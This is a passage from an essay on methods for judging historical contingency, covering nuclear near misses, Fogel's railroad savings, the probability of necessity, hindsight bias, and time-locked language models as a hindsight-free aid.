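Arkhipov had a motive to play down the danger, since he began by attacking the newspaper article that had made the story public. His admission that a mistake was possible therefore carries some weight. The commanders left the incident out of a draft report of December 1962, but they would have done so whether they were hiding it or it had never happened.

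There is fairly good evidence that Savitsky considered using the torpedo, but much weaker evidence about how close he came and whether there was one dangerous moment or two. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concluded that poor communications and failing equipment might have led Soviet commanders to contemplate using nuclear weapons more than once. Even if a torpedo had been launched, whether nuclear war followed would have depended on how the American and Soviet leaders responded.

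### The false alarm of September 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false and told his superiors that it was. He normally worked on the system's software. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) notes that the system had entered service the year before, although it was not fully ready.

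*The Man Who Saved the World*, published by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, credits Petrov with a decision that may have prevented an all-out nuclear war. It could have done so only if a confirmed alarm would have led to a launch. Critics point out that Soviet forces were not set up to fire on a warning alone and planned instead to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. In the 1980s the Soviet Union was also preparing to launch while an attack was under way, but even under that plan it would have waited for nuclear explosions on its own territory.

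The computer automatically sent such alarms up the chain of command, which had at least three levels above Petrov's centre. On this view, even if commanders at every level had believed the alarm, they would at most have issued a preliminary command that made retaliation possible, and no missiles would have followed without explosions.

This is a strong argument against the popular story, but it assumes that leaders would follow their plans in a crisis. It also matters how independently the higher levels would have checked the alarm. If each of the three levels had a 10% chance of accepting a false alarm and judged independently, all three would have accepted it one time in a thousand. If the upper two trusted the level below, the chance would have been one in ten. Petrov did not know what would happen if he confirmed the attack, and nobody knows now. His choice may have been brave, and he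 may have been free to choose otherwise, even if peace did not depend on it.

### Adding up the risk

A small risk becomes much larger when incidents recur. If ten independent incidents each have a 2% chance of ending in disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. That figure changes a great deal if the individual chance is different or the incidents are linked.

| Assumption about the ten incidents | Chance of at least one disaster |
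|---|---|
| Independent, 0.5% each | 5% |
| Independent, 2% each | 18% |
| Independent, 5% each | 40% |
| A 90% chance that the risk is zero every time, and a 10% chance that it is 20% every time | 9% |
| 2% each, but all ten depend on one safeguard that either always works or always fails | 2% |
| 2% for the first five, then 6% because the earlier incidents put forces on alert | 34% |
| 2% for the first five, then 0.5% because operators have fixed the faults | 12% |

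In the fourth row, the average risk per incident is still 2%, but the total risk is half as large. Most of that risk comes from the case where the risk per incident is 20%. In that case, several incidents might each have caused a disaster, but the total measures only the chance of at least one, so the extra ones add nothing to it.

As long as each incident's overall chance stays at 2%, the total is between 2% and 20%, however the incidents are linked. The total can exceed 20% only if some incidents make others more dangerous, as in the row with forces on alert. A historian who multiplies probabilities should therefore check whether the incidents shared a safeguard, a faulty machine or a crisis.

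### Mistaking luck for safety

A near miss can make people overconfident. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argued that managers fail to learn from near misses because they count them as successes and then feel safer. In their first study, participants rated a manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Both students and NASA staff gave similar ratings for the near miss and the success, and lower ones for the failure. In a later experiment, participants received data on past failures, and one group also read a paragraph about near misses. That group felt less at risk and was more likely to choose the riskier option.

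The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) used situations such as a hurricane and a storm threatening an oil rig. People took more risks when they saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that had not occurred, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that had almost happened.

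An incident that ends without a disaster justifies some reassurance, but usually not much. Suppose a manager thinks a hazard is equally likely to be harmless or to have a 4% chance of causing a disaster in each incident, which gives an average risk of 2%. By Bayes' theorem, one incident without a disaster should lower the estimate only to 1.96%, and ten should lower it to about 1.6%.

News of a near miss can also raise the estimate by showing that dangerous incidents are more common than people thought. The story of B-59 was secret until 1995, so anyone who judged the missile crisis from the public record before then left out one of its most dangerous episodes.

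### Reforms that almost passed

Capoccia and Kelemen use the term "near-miss" for a critical juncture that ends with a reform being narrowly rejected. In a later chapter, *Critical Junctures*, Capoccia explains that such failures give researchers negative cases, in which change was possible but did not happen. Suppose a researcher studies six countries that reformed their pensions and finds an economic crisis before each reform. The crises seem to explain the reforms. But if six other countries had similar crises and narrowly rejected the same reform, only half the crises led to reform, and something else must explain the difference.

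Britain's Reform Act of 1832, which widened the right to vote, raises the same problem. Thomas Ertman, whose work Capoccia discusses, points out that people had demanded parliamentary reform since the mid-eighteenth century. The demand rose and fell with economic distress and war, and for decades it did not produce reform. Ertman therefore gives great weight to the decisions a few leaders, especially the Duke of Wellington and Robert Peel, made between 1827 and 1835. Other scholars think pressure for reform had built up over a long time. The earlier failures support Ertman only if that pressure was about as strong then as it was in 1832.

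Politicians reject many ideas that never had a chance, so a researcher should count a rejected proposal as a near miss only if documents show that people with the power to adopt it came close to doing so.

Narrow failures can also have lasting effects. In the 1940s Australian voters approved a constitutional amendment that gave the federal government power over health care, but courts later read a last-minute addition as protecting doctors' right to set their fees. Canada's attempts at health reform narrowly failed in the same decade. By the 1980s the Canadian government faced no such limit and could cap doctors' fees much more freely than Australia's could.

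### When there is a second attempt

A near miss shows at most that the immediate event could have gone differently. The long-run result may still have been hard to avoid, because people often try again. Curt Nichols and Adam Myers studied American presidents who had a chance to replace a weakened political order with a new majority coalition. Some failed, but the change could still come later and much more slowly, in which case the failure shows that the timing was contingent.

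The same support that makes a vote close also makes another attempt more likely. Suppose a reform fails by one vote, and its supporters bring it back five times with a 40% chance of success each time. Their chance of eventually winning is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. If the first defeat discredits the idea and leaves only a 5% chance each time, their overall chance falls to about 23%. *Analyzing Failed Institutional Change Attempts* describes both possibilities. A failed attempt may help later ones, hurt them, or have little effect. To tell which happened, a historian has to find out whether the losing side's leaders kept their seats, money and allies after the vote.

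The same limit applies to averted accidents and attacks. Archduke Franz Ferdinand's escape from the first attack at Sarajevo was good evidence that the attack could have either succeeded or failed, but it gave little reason to expect that he would survive the day, because Princip was still in the city with a gun.

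## Testing whether the outcome would have come about anyway

If the first attack at Sarajevo had killed the archduke, Princip would have been a backup cause of his death. A historian testing whether an outcome depended on a choice has to look for such causes, estimate when they would have taken effect, and follow the altered history for some time afterwards.

### Looking for backup causes

The historian begins by listing whatever else could have produced the same result, which might include other people who wanted it, other groups working towards it, and facts that would have blocked the alternative. If the library committee had voted for the railway yard, the project could still have returned to the market site because the yard's soil was contaminated, or because costs rose and the town already owned the market site.

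The historian next has to check whether each cause was already under way before the choice. A surveyor with a contract to test the soil is a stronger backup than a councillor who might have asked for a test. Budgets, staff and contracts from before the choice are the best evidence. The historian also has to check that the backup didn't depend on the choice. If a councillor opposed the yard only because the chairwoman did, he would not have opposed it if she had voted for it.

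A backup also has to act in time. The historian can estimate how long it would have taken and compare that with the end date in the statement of the outcome. If the question is where the library stood ten years later, a soil survey in the twelfth year would come too late to matter.

Finally, the historian asks whether later events would have pushed the altered history back towards the actual result. Lebow and Levy both include this check in their criteria. The altered history is likely to return to that result when the original pressure persists and the old option stays open. If the council had sold the market site to a supermarket soon after voting for the yard, bad news about the soil could no longer have brought the library back.

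These answers give a rough probability that the outcome would have come about anyway. Suppose there was a 50% chance that the soil would have sent the project back to the market and, if it had not, a 20% chance that rising costs would have. Even if the vote had gone to the yard, the library would have had a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60% chance of ending up in the market.

### Fogel's railroads

Robert Fogel's study of American railroads is the classic attempt to measure how replaceable a cause was. When he began, most economic historians believed that railroads had been indispensable to American growth. In *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth*, Fogel (1962) objected that the evidence showed only that railroads had taken most of the freight from canals and rivers, which a small advantage could explain. A Chicago wheat shipper who made nine cents a bushel could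 raise his profit by 22% if rail saved him two cents. If every shipper had switched to save two cents a bushel, the country would have saved only $3.3 million on its wheat.

Fogel asked what it would have cost in 1890 to ship the same goods between the same places without railroads. He called the extra cost the *social saving*. He first calculated it for wheat, corn, beef and pork shipped from the main Midwestern markets to the East and South.

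Wagons would have been a very poor substitute for railroads. Carrying a ton one mile cost about 25 cents by wagon and less than a cent by rail, and Fogel estimated that relying on wagons alone would have cost over a third of gross national product (GNP), the value of the country's total output. But many of the waterways that could have replaced railroads already existed. All the Midwestern markets were on navigable water, as were 32 of the 43 most important destinations. Another seven were on waterways that had fallen out of use because of competition from railroads.

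Going by freight charges alone, water would have been $38 million cheaper than rail. Fogel then added the costs that those charges left out.

| Extra cost of water transport in 1890 | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Difference in freight charges | −38 |
| Cargo lost on the way | 6 |
| Moving goods from one vessel to another | 16 |
| Holding larger stocks | 48 |
| Wagons to cities away from the water | 20 |
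| Canal and river works that taxes had paid for | 18 |
| **Total** | **70** |

Fogel answered the usual argument for railroads, that boats were slow and could not run for five months of the year, by estimating the cost of keeping larger stocks. He assumed that eastern merchants would have kept an extra month's supply to allow for slow boats and another five months' supply for the closed season. These stocks would have been worth about $297 million. At 6% interest, the money tied up in them would have cost $18 million a year, and storage would have cost another $30 million.

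The $70 million total was about 0.6% of GNP. Fogel described the saving as about 1% and estimated that losing that much would have set the economy back about three months.

Fogel's 1964 book, *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, added the shorter journeys between farms and nearby markets, where the alternative was often a wagon. To reduce the need for wagons, he imagined 37 more canals, totaling 5,000 miles, and used detailed maps to check that engineers could have built them. *Social Savings* (Leunig, 2010), a survey of such studies, reports that Fogel's upper limit for all freight, excluding passengers, was 4.7% of GNP.

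In a review of the book, the economic historian Lance Davis gives its main conclusion as that income per person would have reached its 1 January 1890 level three months later, on 31 March. That delay matches the 1% estimate for long-distance farm goods. By the same conversion, a loss of 4.7% would mean a delay of about fourteen months.

### Criticisms and later estimates

Some of Fogel's assumptions exaggerated the value of railroads. He assumed that without them the same goods would move between the same places, although farmers would probably have moved production closer to their customers. He also assumed that people would ship just as much at a higher price. Leunig notes that a more realistic assumption about demand would reduce the agricultural saving by 28%. Fogel mostly erred in this direction on purpose. If the saving was small even under assumptions that favoured the railroads, he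 could argue that railroads were not indispensable.

Critics also thought Fogel might have underestimated the cost of building or running the backup canals. In *Notes on the Social Saving Controversy* (1979), Fogel replied that doubling the construction cost of his extra canals would raise the agricultural saving only from 1.8% to 1.9% of GNP. But Albert Fishlow, another leading economic historian, arrived at a total saving about twice as large as Fogel's. Davis adds that Fogel proposed a mathematical method for finding the cheapest routes but assumed the solution instead of working it out.

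The most damaging criticism was that the social saving leaves out gains in other industries. Paul David argued in 1969 that cheap transport lets other industries grow, and that some become more efficient as they do. He suggested that the benefits could be ten times as large as the social saving. Leunig agrees in principle but points out that David named no such industries.

*Railroads and American Economic Growth* (Donaldson and Hornbeck 2016) used better data than Fogel had. It calculated the cheapest freight routes between counties and estimated that removing all railroads in 1890 would have cut the value of farmland by 60%. The 2013 version put the loss at 64% and found that feasible new waterways would have made up only 13% of it. The 60% fall amounted to about 3.2% of national output, so it is closer to Fogel's results than it sounds.

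In *Growth Off the Rails*, Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) found a much larger effect in manufacturing. Many factories used less labour and material than would have been efficient, for instance because they could not borrow enough, so an extra dollar spent on these inputs produced more than a dollar's worth of goods. Railroads encouraged such factories to expand, and Fogel did not count this gain. Assuming the population stayed the same, the missing gain was 5.5% of output. Adding this to the 2.7% that they take from Fogel makes the loss about three times his figure.

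The estimated loss without railroads rises to 27% if the population could have been smaller. This estimate assumes that fewer people would have lived in the United States, but that they would have been as well off as people actually were. Much of the 27% therefore reflects a smaller population rather than poorer workers. *Amplified Gains from Transportation* (Hornbeck, 2025) estimates that the loss would still have been 24% if the proposed canals had been built.

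The railroads were thus easier to replace for some outcomes than for others. Boats could have carried grain to New York at a modest extra cost, but on the newer estimates they could not have supported an economy nearly as large. We can't tell from these figures whether Americans could realistically have chosen to do without railroads.

### The probability of necessity

Fogel measured a loss in dollars, but many outcomes either happen or do not. For these, the usual measure is the probability of necessity, the chance that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both did occur. Its simple form is:

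Probability of necessity = 1 − P(outcome without the choice) / P(outcome with the choice)

Suppose the library had a 90% chance of ending up in the market after a vote for the market, and the 60% chance calculated above after a vote for the yard. The probability of necessity is 1 − 60/90, or one third. If 100 towns exactly like this one all voted for the market, 90 would get a library there, but 60 of those would have got one there even after voting for the yard. The vote was necessary in the other 30, a third of the 90.

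So the vote made the result much more likely, but the library would probably have stood in the market even without it. By this formula, the probability of necessity exceeds one half only if the choice more than doubled the chance of the outcome.

*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) examines the assumptions behind such calculations. The short formula requires two assumptions. One is *exogeneity*, which means that nothing that influenced the choice also influenced the outcome by another route. Suppose towns tend to vote for the yard when their market site is too small for a library. The small sites will then be part of the reason few of these towns' libraries end up in the market, and a historian who ignores this will overestimate the effect of the vote.

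*Monotonicity* means that the choice never prevented the outcome. This could fail if a vote for the market sometimes provoked the traders into a lawsuit that forced the library out, in towns where it would have moved back to the market after a vote for the yard. Suppose this would happen in 10 of the 100 towns. Those 10 are among the 60 with a library in the market after a vote for the yard, but not among the 90 with one there after a vote for the market. Only 50 towns would then have a library in the market either way, so the vote was necessary in 40 of the 90, or 44%. The same 60% and 90% are therefore consistent with any answer from 33% to 44%.

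Even a perfect experiment could not narrow this range by itself, because each town votes only one way and nobody sees what would have happened if it had voted the other way. *Causal Attribution Analysis for Continuous Outcomes* makes the same general point about deciding whether an earlier cause produced an observed outcome.

A single historical case is even harder. The decision happened only once, so there are no frequencies to count. The people who made it usually had reasons that also affected what happened next, which breaks the first assumption. A historian can use the formula to check whether a conclusion is consistent with the two probabilities behind it, but those probabilities are judgements.

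### Finding the missing probability elsewhere

The probability of the outcome is often harder to judge after the alternative than after the actual choice, but similar places that chose the alternative can help. If ten similar towns voted to build their libraries in the railway yard and six still built them in the market, 60% is a reasonable first estimate of the chance that a town that chose the market would have built its library there even after voting for the yard.

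Ten towns are very few, though, and by the usual statistical standard, six out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%. If the other probability is 90%, the probability of necessity could then be anywhere from 2% to 71%. The towns may also have copied one another, in which case they provide less evidence than ten separate decisions.

Comparisons can also test an explanation of why a cause was replaceable. If waterways explain why American railroads saved so little, railroads should have saved more in countries with fewer canals. Leunig finds some support for this. Estimated savings in Mexico and Brazil, which had few canals, run from about 20% to 40% of national income, close to Fogel's figure for an America with only wagons. But the estimates are low for Russia (4.6%), Colombia (4.8%) and China (0.5%). Those countries may have built too few railroads, had good rivers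 or traded less internally. The researchers also studied different years and made different assumptions, so some of the variation may come from their methods.

An earlier period in the same country may be a closer match, but a cause can become harder to replace over time. One study put the social saving from British steam engines in 1800 at only about 0.2% of national output. Leunig expects a much higher figure for a later date, because there were eventually too many engines for water power to replace. Using the 1800 figure to judge the importance of steam in 1860 would badly underestimate it.

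### Critical event analysis

In *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis*, García-Montoya and Mahoney offer a way to assess an event and its effects together. They developed the method further in *Critical Event Analysis in Case Study Research* (2023). They define a critical event as a contingent event that was causally important for an outcome in a particular case.

Some researchers use "contingent" to mean unexpected. They imagine the ways a situation could have developed, called possible worlds, and measure contingency as the share of those worlds in which the event does not happen. Nobody can count possible worlds, so the share depends on the researcher's theory of the situation. This is compatible with Mahoney's view that the real probability of a past event is either 1 or 0, but two researchers with different theories can disagree about how contingent the same event was.

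A researcher can judge an event's causal importance by how necessary and how sufficient it was for the outcome. To assess necessity, the researcher looks for the possible world closest to ours in which the event is missing but the outcome still occurs. If even that world is very different from ours, the event was nearly necessary. To assess sufficiency, the researcher keeps the event and looks for the smallest change in the surrounding circumstances that would have prevented the outcome. If that change is large, the event was nearly sufficient.

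To count as critical, an event must score well above 50% on at least one of these measures and well above zero on both. With the same figures of 90% and 60%, the library vote meets this test. It was 90% sufficient, because the library nearly always followed it, and 40% necessary, because the library ends up somewhere else in 40% of the worlds where the vote goes the other way. If the vote was also unexpected, it was a critical event, even though the library would probably have stood in the market without it. A historian who wants to know whether the outcome was contingent should therefore look at necessity separately.

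García-Montoya and Mahoney allow that an outcome may have no critical event behind it. Many small causes may instead push in the same direction, so that removing any one of them changes little. They advise testing this gradual explanation as a rival to the critical-event one. *The logic of counterfactual analysis in case study explanation* concludes that comparing two necessary causes under the minimal-rewrite rule tends to favour small and contingent events. So if an accident seems to have mattered more than a long-standing condition, the method may be part of the reason.

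### Why one unlikely scenario does not make history inevitable

A detailed alternative history usually has a low probability, because every step in it has to happen. Suppose a vote for the yard would have led to the library being built there only if the council confirmed the vote, the soil passed its survey, the owner sold, the bank lent the money and the builder finished the work. If each step had an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

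The 67% is the chance that this scenario would have broken down, not the chance that the library would have ended up in the market anyway. After a breakdown, the council might have gone back to the market, chosen an old school, or dropped the project. If it would have gone back to the market half the time, the chance of a library there was about 34%.

If a vote for the market gave the library a 90% chance of being there, the probability of necessity is about 63% using the correct figure of 34%, but only 25% using the mistaken figure of 67%. The mistake therefore makes a result that probably depended on the vote look as if it would probably have happened anyway.

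The actual outcome also came about through a series of steps, and we could make it look just as unlikely as the alternative by describing each one. To compare the two fairly, we would describe both in the same detail and add up the probabilities of all the routes to each.

The same reasoning helps Harvey's case that President Gore would have invaded Iraq. Five steps at 85% each gave a 44% chance of war by the route Harvey described. A clash with Iraqi forces or a later crisis might also have led to war, so if the 85% figures are right, 44% is the minimum chance of war under Gore. A critic who thinks war was unlikely has to show that the other routes were unlikely too.

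## Correcting for hindsight and for one's own theory

All these tests rely on probabilities, and the person estimating them usually knows what happened and has a theory about why. Experiments show that knowing an outcome makes it seem more likely than it looked beforehand, and that a favourite theory makes some alternatives hard to accept. Imagining the alternatives in detail reduces both problems but can make the alternatives seem too likely.

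### How knowing the outcome changes the estimate

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable or inevitable once it is known. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured it in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He needed a real conflict whose result his participants would not know, so he chose the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. In a short passage, participants read that the Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men but were brave and knew how to fight in the mountains, and that the British officers learned caution only after some sharp defeats.

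One group read the passage without an ending. Four other groups each read it with a different ending added as fact, so three of them received a false ending. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the information in the passage.

| Ending | Average estimate with no ending given | Average estimate from people told that this ending happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true ending) | 34% | 57% |
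| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Believing that an ending had happened raised participants' estimates of its probability by about 18 percentage points on average, even when the ending was false. It also changed which facts in the passage they considered relevant. A historian who knows the result may therefore choose the wrong evidence before estimating any probabilities.

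In another experiment, Fischhoff told people the ending and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still gave that ending too high a probability.

Hindsight bias is usually moderate. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault et al., 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations between the estimates of people who knew the outcome and those of people who did not. If estimates follow a bell curve, about 65% of people who know the outcome give it a higher probability than the average person who doesn't.

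Even a moderate bias can reverse a judgment about contingency. Suppose an outcome had a 90% chance after the actual choice and a 40% chance after the alternative. The probability of necessity is then 1 − 40/90, or 56%. If hindsight raises the estimate for the alternative by 18 points, to 58%, the probability of necessity falls to 36%, and an outcome that probably depended on the choice seems likely to have happened anyway.

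### Experts and their theories

For *Theory-Driven Reasoning About Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (1999), the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had edited the 1996 volume on counterfactuals with Belkin, asked specialists on the Soviet Union to judge several counterfactuals. One was that Soviet communism would have become milder decades earlier if the party had removed Stalin in the late 1920s or early 1930s. Conservative experts tended to reject this because they saw repression as part of the system. Liberal experts were more willing to accept it.

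Tetlock then described imaginary discoveries in the Soviet archives to experts, some supporting such claims and some contradicting them. Experts found more fault with the research when its conclusion was unwelcome. So new documents may not settle a dispute about contingency, because each side can apply a stricter standard to the other side's evidence.

He also followed up on experts' forecasts. Experts whose forecasts had failed often said they had almost been right. Someone who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power could point to the attempted coup of August 1991 and argue that it had nearly succeeded. Experts whose forecasts had come true had little reason to look for near misses. A historian who sees a near miss should therefore ask whether they would have noticed it if it had counted against their theory.

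In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Tetlock and Lebow studied professional observers of world politics, including political scientists and historians. They asked about close calls, in which a small change might have altered the course of history. The scenarios concerned the outbreak of the First World War, the outcomes of both world wars, and the absence of nuclear war during the Cold War.

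Experts tended to reject scenarios that conflicted with their theories. Those who believed that states reliably combine against any power that threatens to dominate them were more likely to reject scenarios in which Germany came to dominate Europe. Those who trusted nuclear deterrence were more likely to reject scenarios in which the Cold War became a nuclear war. Resistance was strongest among experts who held such a theory and also preferred simple explanations and definite answers.

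An expert can reject a close call by denying that the small change could have happened, by denying that it would have had the supposed effect, or by arguing that later events would have restored the original course. Asking experts for a separate estimate on each point shows where they disagree. Lebow and Levy, for example, disagree about Sarajevo on the third point.

The experts may still be right despite these findings, because a theory with strong support from other cases is a good reason to doubt a scenario that conflicts with it. But if we can predict an expert's verdict from a questionnaire about their general beliefs, we learn little about the particular case from the verdict. Ten experts who share a theory may also provide hardly more evidence than one.

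### When the alternatives add up to too much

In a study of the Cuban missile crisis, Tetlock and Lebow also tested whether imagining alternatives in detail would make experts less certain that history had to turn out as it did. Experts estimated how likely a peaceful ending had been at successive points, and separately how likely the more violent endings had been. Since the crisis had to end one way or the other, the two estimates for any day should have added up to 100%.

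Some experts judged all the violent endings as a single category. Others first unpacked the category, splitting it by how far the fighting spread, how many people died and whether anyone used nuclear weapons. Unpacking made these experts think that violent endings had remained possible for longer. It also made their estimates inconsistent, because their probabilities for peaceful and violent endings added up to more than 100%.

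The same thing happens outside history. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported in *Support Theory* (1994) that people estimated, on average, that 58% of deaths were from natural causes. When others estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the three figures added up to 73%. A specific description reminds people of possibilities they would otherwise overlook, but they tend to give each one too much weight.

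Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reported that this error was larger among "foxes", experts who draw on many ideas and are comfortable with exceptions, than among "hedgehogs", who explain most things by one big idea. Foxes were better forecasters in general but were more likely to give too much weight to a series of plausible scenarios. Unpacking is therefore most useful for a historian who is sure that nothing else could have happened, while one who already sees many possibilities needs to check that the probabilities of all the outcomes add up to 100%.

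A simple correction is to divide each estimate by the sum of all the estimates. Suppose a historian first gives the missile crisis a 70% chance of ending peacefully and a 30% chance of ending in violence. She then splits the violent endings into four kinds and estimates each one: fighting confined to Cuba (25%), fighting that spreads to Berlin (15%), a limited use of nuclear weapons (10%) and general nuclear war (5%). These add up to 55%, so the total for all endings is now 125%. After the correction, the chance of peace is 70/125, or 56%.

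But she has unpacked only one set of outcomes. If she also divides the peaceful endings into a secret deal (40%), a public exchange of concessions (25%) and American acceptance of the missiles (20%), her estimate for peace rises to 85%.

| | Neither side unpacked | Only violence unpacked | Both sides unpacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful endings | 70% | 70% | 85% |
| Violent endings | 30% | 55% | 55% |
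| Total | 100% | 125% | 140% |
| Chance of peace after rescaling | 70% | 56% | 61% |

The last column is the fairest comparison because it treats both sides alike. Rescaling makes the figures consistent but can't make them accurate, and different categories would give a different answer. The historian should report the range from 56% to 70% and find out which scenario causes the gap. If most of the extra risk comes from fighting over Berlin, she can look for evidence that either government was preparing for it.

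People also more readily imagine undoing an unusual event than a normal one, and a late event than an early one. Dale Miller and Saku Gunasegaram showed the second tendency in 1990 with a story about two men who would each win $1,000 if their coins matched. The first man tossed heads and the second tossed tails. Most readers found it easier to imagine a different result for the second toss, although a different first toss would also have won the money.

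The wrong turn at Sarajevo was unusual and late, so it comes to mind much more easily than an ordinary decision taken months earlier in Vienna. This doesn't make it unimportant, but a historian should look for equally small changes earlier on before deciding that everything depended on the last one.

Girotto and colleagues found in 2007 that when people imagine how a failure could have been avoided, those who read about it tend to change the person's choices, whereas those who experienced it tend to change the circumstances. If this also holds for historical decisions, historians will exaggerate how far a result depended on choices, and the memoirists they read will exaggerate the role of circumstances.

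### Remedies and the evidence for them

Warning people about hindsight bias does not seem to help much. Fischhoff found in 1977 that telling people about the bias, or urging them to try harder, did not remove it.

A better approach is to keep the outcome from the judge. Fischhoff's group that was not told the ending shows that this works when the judge doesn't know what happened. For an obscure decision, a historian could give a colleague a file of documents dated before the outcome and ask for an estimate. Someone who knows the ending should select the documents by a fixed rule, such as taking all the cabinet papers from one month, because hindsight also affects which documents seem relevant. This approach works much less well for famous events, because nearly every historian knows how they ended.

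For people who already know the outcome, arguing the opposite case is the best-supported correction. Paul Slovic and Fischhoff found in 1977 that hindsight bias shrank when people had to explain how a different result could have happened. Arkes and colleagues tested a similar method on 194 neuropsychologists in *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias* (1988). The participants read a case history with three possible diagnoses, and some learned which one was supposedly correct. Fewer showed hindsight bias if they had to give one reason for each diagnosis.

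Asking for too many reasons can strengthen hindsight bias. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker returned to the war between the British and the Gurkhas in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002). Participants who were asked to list ten ways it could have ended differently found the task hard and judged the real ending more inevitable. They apparently took the difficulty as a sign that there were few alternatives. One or two good arguments for each outcome are therefore better than a long list.

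Historians can also write down their estimates before they trace the consequences. They would record how likely the chairwoman was to vote for the yard before considering where the library would have stood. Otherwise they may lower the first estimate because they dislike where the second step leads. There is good evidence that memory can't replace a written record. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various results. The students later remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. It is much less certain that recording the steps in this order makes counterfactual judgments more accurate.

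The case for using judges with opposed theories is also indirect. Tetlock's results show that judges from one school of thought are likely to share errors. Judges from different schools could agree, before seeing new evidence, on what would change their minds, which would make it harder for them to reject an unwelcome document afterwards. Averaging many people's forecasts often improves accuracy, but researchers can't check an average of judgments about what Gore would have done as president, as they can check forecasts against what happens.

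### Language models with a cutoff date

Language models may offer another way to judge a choice without knowledge of its outcome. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict which words come next. A time-locked language model learns only from texts written before a set date.

The cheaper option is to ask an ordinary model to write as if it were in the past. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 and told it to continue them in the same style. A second model, trained to estimate a text's date, placed most of the continuations around the twenty-first century. Giving GPT-4o twenty examples instead of one did not help.

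Additional training on period texts made the imitation more convincing, but it left the model's knowledge of later history in place. Underwood and colleagues showed expert readers four answers to the same question and asked them to find the one from a real period source. The readers still chose correctly 56% of the time, but they picked a specially trained model's answer 30% of the time.

Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old texts. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, the largest of those below, in April 2026. A team of economic historians made Ranke-4B, a family of models with different cutoff dates. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, describe TypewriterLM, whose texts end just before the First World War, and test how well such models keep to their cutoffs. The table gives the number of tokens (words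 or parts of words) each model was trained on, and that paper's results for the conversational versions of two models.

| | talkie | TypewriterLM | Ranke-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | 1930 | 1913 | Various dates from 1913 to 1946 |
| Training text | 260 billion tokens | 54 billion tokens | 80 billion tokens |
| Earlier events recalled with the correct year | 34.5% | 6.2% | Not tested |
| Earlier events recalled, ignoring the year | 53.3% | 20.3% | Not tested |
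| Later events recalled, ignoring the year | 0.9% | 0.6% | Not tested |

The low figures for later events are encouraging but partly reflect how little the models can recall about any event. TypewriterLM gave correct information about only a fifth of the earlier events, so its training text might have covered some later events that it couldn't describe. The test also used only events that a modern model, Google's Gemini, could identify.

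Later knowledge gets into date-filtered training text by several routes. Libraries add modern notes to scanned books, and catalogues may date a journal by the year it began. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's knowledge of the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to volumes that had passed the date filter in this way. They also report that talkie correctly identified who was US president in 1936, six years after its cutoff.

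Training a model to hold a conversation can also introduce modern influence. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing talkie* that talkie's makers used one modern Claude model to judge its answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. They acknowledged that this inevitably shaped its behaviour, and an earlier, smaller version had started answering in modern-style lists. TypewriterLM's makers reduced the risk by taking its training answers from historical documents, although they still used a modern model to write some of the questions. A historian who wants an estimate free of hindsight should therefore prefer a model's version from before conversational training, even though that version is harder to question.

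### What surprise at an event measures

Luo and colleagues also used the models to measure how surprising 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines were, covering 1700 to 2025. They gave each model a sentence describing an event and its year, and calculated the probability that the model assigned to those words. If the probability is *p*, the surprise in bits is −log₂(*p*), so a description with a probability of one in eight has a surprise of 3 bits. They divided the surprise by the length of the text so that descriptions would not score higher just for being long.

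For the time-locked models, surprise began to rise around the cutoff and stayed higher for later events. It stayed roughly flat for Llama, a modern model whose training data probably covered nearly all of the events. This is good evidence that the cutoffs mostly work.

The surprise of a model from just before an event measures how predictable the texts of the time made a description of that event, not whether the event was contingent. In the library example, suppose every newspaper in town expected the new library to go to the railway yard because nobody had tested the soil. A model trained on those newspapers would show high surprise at a library in the market, although the contamination made that result almost certain. If the newspapers had all expected the market while the chairwoman was privately undecided, the model would show little surprise at the market, even though the result depended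 on her vote.

The texts may also be a poor guide to what people expected. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's material comes from books in Harvard's library, and most of it dates from the nineteenth century. If the model assigned a low probability to the outbreak of war in 1914, this might reflect what English-language authors had written in 1850 more than what ministers in Vienna feared in 1913. Published books also leave out secrets, so a model trained on everything published by the end of 1962 would have no information about the danger on board the submarine B-59.

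The score also depends on wording. An unfamiliar name or a modern phrase raises it, regardless of what people expected. A fairer test would compare descriptions of several possible outcomes, written in the same style and at the same length. Even then, the result would only describe expectations, which can help a historian check whether an outcome seems obvious only in hindsight. Finding out whether the outcome depended on a choice still requires evidence about the choice and the backup causes.

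### How well models represent the past

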